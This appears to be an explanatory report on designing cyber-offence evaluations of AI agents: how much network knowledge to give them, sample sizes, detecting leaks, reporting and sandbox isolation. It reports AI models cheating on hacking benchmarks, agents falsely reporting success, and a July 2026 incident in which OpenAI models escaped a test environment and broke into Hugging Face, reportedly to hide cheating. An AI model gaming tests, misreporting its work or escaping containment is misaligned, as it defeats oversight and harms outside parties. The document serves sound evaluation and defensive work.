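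General expertise also differs from knowledge of a particular network. Cochise, the most successful of the earlier systems on this network, specialises in Windows networks. Its built-in methods for attacking such networks can help even if the agent has no map of the target.

Peng and colleagues also found that memory mattered when an attack had to exploit several flaws in sequence, although they tested web applications, not networks. On one such challenge, about 17% of runs completed the whole sequence. They argue that success on long attacks depends on whether an agent records important facts, keeps them and uses them in later decisions. CHECKMATE's planner does part of this by maintaining a list of known facts.

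Better memory may also explain why models stopped needing hints on OpenAI's retailer range. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can compress its earlier work and continue when its context is full, and OpenAI let it use up to ten contexts in these tests. OpenAI considers this ability to sustain long tasks one of the main reasons for the model's better cybersecurity results, because exploring many routes produces long logs that quickly fill the context. OpenAI didn't publish results for the same model on the ranges without this ability, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from memory rather than better attack skills.

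## What should a test tell the agent, and how should it measure the difference?

Before writing an agent's briefing, a tester should decide which intruder the agent represents. Incident reports and official warnings suggest that most real intruders start with partial knowledge of the network.

### What four kinds of intruder know

An outsider starts with public information. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, describes Volt Typhoon, a group the agencies attribute to the Chinese state. Before breaking in, the group searched its victims' websites and used search engines that list systems exposed to the internet. The agencies say the group researched network topologies, security measures and the people who ran the network.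 Most outsiders probably prepare less thoroughly, but even a casual one can find a target's public addresses and some of its software.

Many outsiders get in without an exploit. In the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, attackers got in through exploits in 32% of intrusions and through phone calls that tricked staff in another 11% (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). A test that requires the agent to exploit its way in from outside represents only about a third of those intrusions.

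Other intruders buy their access. The intruder got in through an earlier compromise in 10% of Mandiant's cases and in 30% of those involving ransomware (malware that locks or steals data for ransom). Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) also lists access brokers, criminals who sell entry to networks, as a common route for ransomware groups.

Sellers of network access differ in how much they tell buyers. *Compromise for Sale* (2025), by the security company Rapid7, covers six months of offers on three criminal forums. Over 70% of the offers included user privileges as well as a way in. According to Cyberint, another security company, sellers keep the victim's identity vague but often state the level of privilege, the number of machines, the antivirus software and the data within reach. A buyer who knows a network has 400 machines still doesn't know which ones matter. Some sellers offer more. The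 FBI's *Iranian Cyber Actors’ Brute Force and Credential Access Activity Compromises Critical Infrastructure* (2024) warns of intruders who explored the networks they had entered and probably sold descriptions of those networks along with the credentials.

Other buyers may get little more than a foothold. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group can hardly map a network in 22 seconds, so the second probably has to explore it. The first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, though, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026).

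An insider may know almost everything about the network or very little. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* includes anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. That covers an administrator who maintains the network map, a repair person with a badge, and a former employee whose knowledge is out of date. Peng and colleagues note that testers usually simulate insiders with grey-box tests, but the tester still has to decide which insider to simulate.

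An intruder who has been inside a network for a long time comes closest to full knowledge of it. CISA and its partners found signs that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some networks for at least five years. It did little there except explore and repeatedly steal the database of user accounts to keep its credentials current. But some of its commands looked "exploratory or experimental" to investigators, so even this group still had things to learn.

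| Intruder | Likely knowledge at the start | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public addresses, exposed services, names of staff | Most of the internal map and configurations |
| Buyer of access | A login or foothold, its privileges, sometimes the number of machines | Often the map, and usually the vulnerability list |
| Insider | A login and whatever the job requires | Anything outside the job, and recent changes for a former employee |
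| Long-resident intruder | The map, many credentials, security measures, staff habits | Recent changes, and flaws it has had no reason to look for |

The step budget should also match the intruder that the test represents. Peng and colleagues report that about 71% of commercial penetration tests are done within a single week, but Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program for keeping access to a network, lasted an average of 393 days.

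### Disclose or withhold?

Full knowledge is the better choice for testing whether an attack is beyond the agent. If an agent has the map, the vulnerability list and the route and still can't reach machine 12, it would presumably do no better with less information. The tester therefore doesn't have to guess what an intruder might have found out beforehand.

Extra information sometimes lowers a language-model agent's score, as it did for one agent in *CVE-Bench*. A tester who wants an upper estimate should therefore include some runs with less information and use the highest score. That estimate applies only to the agent, tools and budget tested.

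Full knowledge also makes it easier to test one skill at a time. If the agent already knows where the flaw is, a failure to exploit it can't be due to poor scanning. Runs are also shorter because the agent needs few steps for discovery.

Success with full knowledge of the network shows only that the agent could help someone who already has that knowledge. To forecast how far the agent would get by itself, the tester has to withhold whatever an intruder would lack. Success under those conditions is strong evidence that the agent can both explore and attack, but failure is weaker evidence of safety, because the agent may have needed only one fact or password that a person could supply. Nearly 40% of the offers of network access in Rapid7's study cost between $500 and $1,000, so a foothold that the agent can't gain by itself may be cheap to buy.

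A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous should show that it fails even when given full knowledge of the network. Anyone who claims that a model can break into networks unaided should show that it succeeds without that knowledge.

### Adding one item at a time

To measure the information effect, a tester could use a series of six briefings. On the network of twelve machines, they might look like this:

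| Briefing | What it adds | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal only | The file that the agent has to read | Everything else |
| 2. Address range | The range that contains the twelve machines | Which addresses are in use, and everything about the machines |
| 3. Network map | Three stages of four machines, and how one stage opens the next | What each machine runs |
| 4. Host configurations | The system, software versions and protections on each machine | Which machines have the flaw |
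| 5. Vulnerability list | The flaw is on machines 3, 6 and 12 | The order of attack |
| 6. Route | Take 3, then 6, then 12 | How to carry out each exploit |

The wording of the goal affects how much the agent has to discover. An instruction to take control of machine 12 identifies the target, while an instruction to read the payroll file leaves the agent to find the machine that holds it.

On this network, the map and the vulnerability list together are enough to work out the route, so if the agent does better with the sixth briefing, that would suggest it planned poorly without it.

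The series measures the value of each item only when the agent already has the earlier ones. In the twelve-machine calculation, the map saved much more without the vulnerability list than with it. The series provides the map before the list, so it measures the larger saving. A seventh briefing, with the vulnerability list but no map, would show how much the two overlap.

The series leaves out credentials because they change what the agent can do as well as what it knows. The tester can give every agent the same foothold, or run the series both with and without a login. A forecast about a particular intruder needs its own briefing, which may not match any of the six. For an intruder who bought access, the briefing might consist of one login, its privileges and the number of machines on the network.

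Everything else should stay the same: the model version, the general instructions, the tools, the agent's memory and the step budget. Peng and colleagues compared 13 open-source agents using the same language model and experimental conditions. The supplied facts should also appear in the same place and format each time, so that an agent doesn't do better just because one briefing is easier to read.

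A program should assign the briefings at random. Otherwise the tester might run all the informed agents first and the uninformed ones a month later, after the provider had updated the model. Anyone who judges the results by hand should not know which briefing the agent received.

The experiment also needs many new networks. Simon and colleagues criticise earlier work on learning attackers for typically evaluating them on fixed topologies. A simulator can generate a new network almost instantly, but virtual machines take time to set up and reset. This delay is a serious obstacle to training an agent for millions of steps, and a smaller one to testing a finished agent a few hundred times. The network generator should vary the software, the number of stages and the positions of the exploitable machines. The tester should also keep some network designs out of the agent's development.

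### Making ignorance real

Withholding the network map from the agent makes little difference if one quick scan reveals it, so a test network has to be about as hard to explore as a real one.

The test network should contain dead ends, which are machines that the agent can take over but that bring it no closer to the goal. It should also contain patched machines that report the same software version as a vulnerable one. Suppose an attack has three stages, each with four machines that report the same version, and only one of the four is vulnerable. Scanning for versions doesn't help the attacker find the vulnerable machine, so it has to try 7.5 exploits on average instead of three. Scans should also miss some machines, as they do in practice.

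These obstacles must be present in the network under every briefing, and the tester should base the number of obstacles on real networks. For example, an organisation could compare its scan results with its inventory to count the machines its scans miss. Without such a check, the uninformed agent may face a harder search than any real intruder would, which would exaggerate the information effect.

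A test should penalize noisy scans. Suppose each scan in the twelve-machine network carries a 10% risk of detection, and detection ends the attack. An attacker that scans until it knows which machine to exploit in each stage would reach the goal only about half the time, while an attacker with the map and the vulnerability list would always reach it because it doesn't need to scan. With a 2% risk per scan, the first attacker would succeed 87% of the time, and with no risk, it would do as well as the second.

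A tester can create this risk by using ordinary monitoring software to cut off the agent after a set number of alerts. Or the tester can let the attack continue and score its stealth separately. *PentestJudge* (2025) describes a way to judge agents on stealth and the stability of the target systems, as well as on whether they reached their goal.

The tester could represent a former employee by giving the agent a map from before the last round of changes. Comparing the agent's results with those it gets from a current map would show how much worse it does when it relies on an old one.

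### Looking for leaks

An agent can learn information the tester meant to withhold. A machine might have a name like "final-target", or the prompt might mention the software that contains the flaw. A scanner's configuration file might list all the machines, much as NASim's list of actions shows their addresses. File dates can also reveal the vulnerable program if it is the only one installed on the day of the test.

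CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, discovered such a leak in Cybench, a set of hacking problems based on past competitions, many of which have public write-ups. Agents had found the solution to one challenge in a configuration file. CAISI also caught models searching the internet for walkthroughs. It calls this kind of cheating solution contamination. The other kind is grader gaming, in which a model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. For example, some models crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

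Leaks are especially damaging when a test measures the effect of giving agents information. If a file reveals the network map, it helps only the agents that weren't given the map. The gap between the two groups' scores then shrinks, and the agents that weren't given the map appear to be good at discovery.

Before the experiment, the tester can check for leaks by asking the agent to guess which machine in the first stage is exploitable. The agent gets the prompt, the tool descriptions and the machine names, but can't run a scan. Over 100 networks like the one with twelve machines, it should be right about 25 times if nothing has leaked. It would be right 34 or more times by luck in only about 3% of such checks, so a score that high suggests a leak. The tester can then give the machines random names and repeat the check to see whether the names were responsible.

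Other leaks appear only during the attack, so testers have to check the transcripts afterwards. CAISI has several language models review each transcript and rate their confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10. It counted a detection when the average rating was at least 5. Testers should expect to find some cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one study of cyber tasks tried to get around the rules.

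A new network has no published walkthrough that could leak into the model's training data. The data may still cover the network's individual flaws, but this matters less than in a test on a single program, because knowing how a flaw works doesn't reveal which machine has it.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs with the map and 40% without it. A short experiment could easily miss this difference or show one of a very different size. The usual approximation for the number of independent runs needed with each briefing is:

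```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For success rates of 60% and 40%, *n* is about 95.

| Success rates | Difference in percentage points | Runs with each briefing |
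|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 40 | 21 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 95 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 | 389 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs. With 30 runs for each briefing, as in OpenAI's August 2025 tests, the true rates would have to be about as far apart as 67% and 33% to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The full series of six briefings would take 570 runs, at 95 per briefing. Comparing each briefing with the next takes five comparisons, each of which could show a false difference by chance. If the comparisons were independent, at least one would do so about 23% of the time. The tester can choose one main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory, or use a 1% significance level for each comparison, which raises the number of runs to about 141 per briefing.

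These figures all assume that the runs are independent, and repeated runs on one network are not. If the agent overlooks a badly hidden machine once, it will probably overlook it again. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if results on the same network are no more alike than results on different ones, and 1 if all the runs on a network have the same result. With *m* runs on each network:

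```
effective number of runs = total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]
```

If *ρ* is 0.5 and the agent attacks each network five times, 95 runs provide about as much information as 32 independent runs. To match 95 independent runs, the tester would need 285 runs on 57 networks. If all 95 runs took place on one network, they would provide about as much information as two independent runs. They would give a precise success rate for that network but almost no information about others.

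*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes an experiment in which three language models each attacked 13 targets five times, for a total of 195 runs. Each model had 65 runs, but on only 13 different targets. The experiment counted a target as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded, which left 13 results per model. This rule also makes models look more alike. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 40% becomes 92% over five attempts, and a rate of 60% becomes 99%, so a difference of 20 points shrinks to seven.

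Networks built from one template can also resemble each other, so 95 networks from five templates are worth fewer than 95 independent ones.

A tester can use fewer runs by testing the agent on each network once with each briefing, because differences in difficulty between networks then don't affect the comparison. Suppose the map turns failure into success on 24% of networks and success into failure on 4%. The tester could then detect the 20-point difference with about 53 networks, or 106 runs, compared with 190 runs when every run uses a different network. The agent must not remember anything from the earlier run, and the order of the briefings should be random.

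### What to report

Testers should report the success rate for each briefing at several step budgets, because the budget alone can create or remove most of the difference between briefings. This needs few extra runs. If the tester allows 500 steps and records when the agent reaches the goal, they can use the same runs to estimate how it would have done with 100 or 200. This is only an estimate because an agent that knows its limit may pace itself differently.

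The difference between briefings needs a margin of error. If an agent succeeds in 57 of 95 independent runs with the map and 38 of 95 without it, the measured effect is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 34. A score of zero is also uncertain, because an agent that fails all 30 of its runs could still have a true success rate of almost 10%.

A test should score discovery and exploitation separately. *PentestEval* (2025) divides a penetration test into six stages and evaluates language models on each across 12 scenarios. The models performed especially poorly at gathering weaknesses, deciding on an attack and writing exploits. An overall success rate would not have shown these differences between stages.

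To measure discovery, the tester can compare the agent's findings with the true map of the network and count the machines, connections and flaws it found. Two separate counts are useful, one of what appeared in the agent's tool output and one of what the agent could still list at the end. An agent that scores high on the first and low on the second explores well but forgets or misreads what it finds.

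Exploitation is harder to score fairly when agents have different information. An uninformed agent attacks only the machines it has found, which may be the easiest ones. A test therefore measures exploitation best in runs that give every agent the vulnerability list and enough access to reach the target machine.

The tester should confirm success by checking the target, since an agent's own report is unreliable. Eight of the 13 open-source agents that Peng and colleagues tested reported a false secret string on at least one challenge. Some mistook other encoded text for the answer. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem.

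Other researchers also need enough material to check the result. CAISI recommends sharing transcripts or details of the configuration and review process, because this makes cheating easier to spot and shows whether conditions were consistent. In this kind of experiment, those details should include the full text of each briefing and the number of runs with suspected cheating under each. CAISI suggests releasing solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data. If the networks are generated, the tester could publish those already used and keep the generator private for future tests.

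### Keeping the agent on the test network

An agent with a map also knows which machines it has permission to attack. Without one, it has to work out which machines are in scope, and it could mistake a stranger's machine for part of the target. The tester could set a boundary without revealing much about where the machines are by authorising a large range of addresses, for example 65,536 with only twelve in use. But the first briefing in the series doesn't include a range, so the test network itself has to contain the agent.

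In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the National Law Review, the models had no direct internet access but could download software packages through a proxy. OpenAI had also turned off some of the controls that normally prevent risky cyber activity, to measure the models' full capability. OpenAI first said the models were looking for solutions to *ExploitGym*, the benchmark used in the test. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes a later account, in which the agents had already cheated and were trying to learn how to hide it.

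A rule in the briefing is therefore not a strong enough safeguard, however much the agent knows about its target. The test network should have no connection to the outside, even through services the agent needs, such as package downloads. The tester can copy the packages in beforehand, watch for attempts to leave the network, and stop the run if one occurs.

Isolation also cuts the agent off from the web, where a real intruder would look up known flaws. The tester can partly make up for this by putting a saved copy of the CVE catalogue and some general documentation inside the test network. Every agent then has the same reference material, and none can find a walkthrough.
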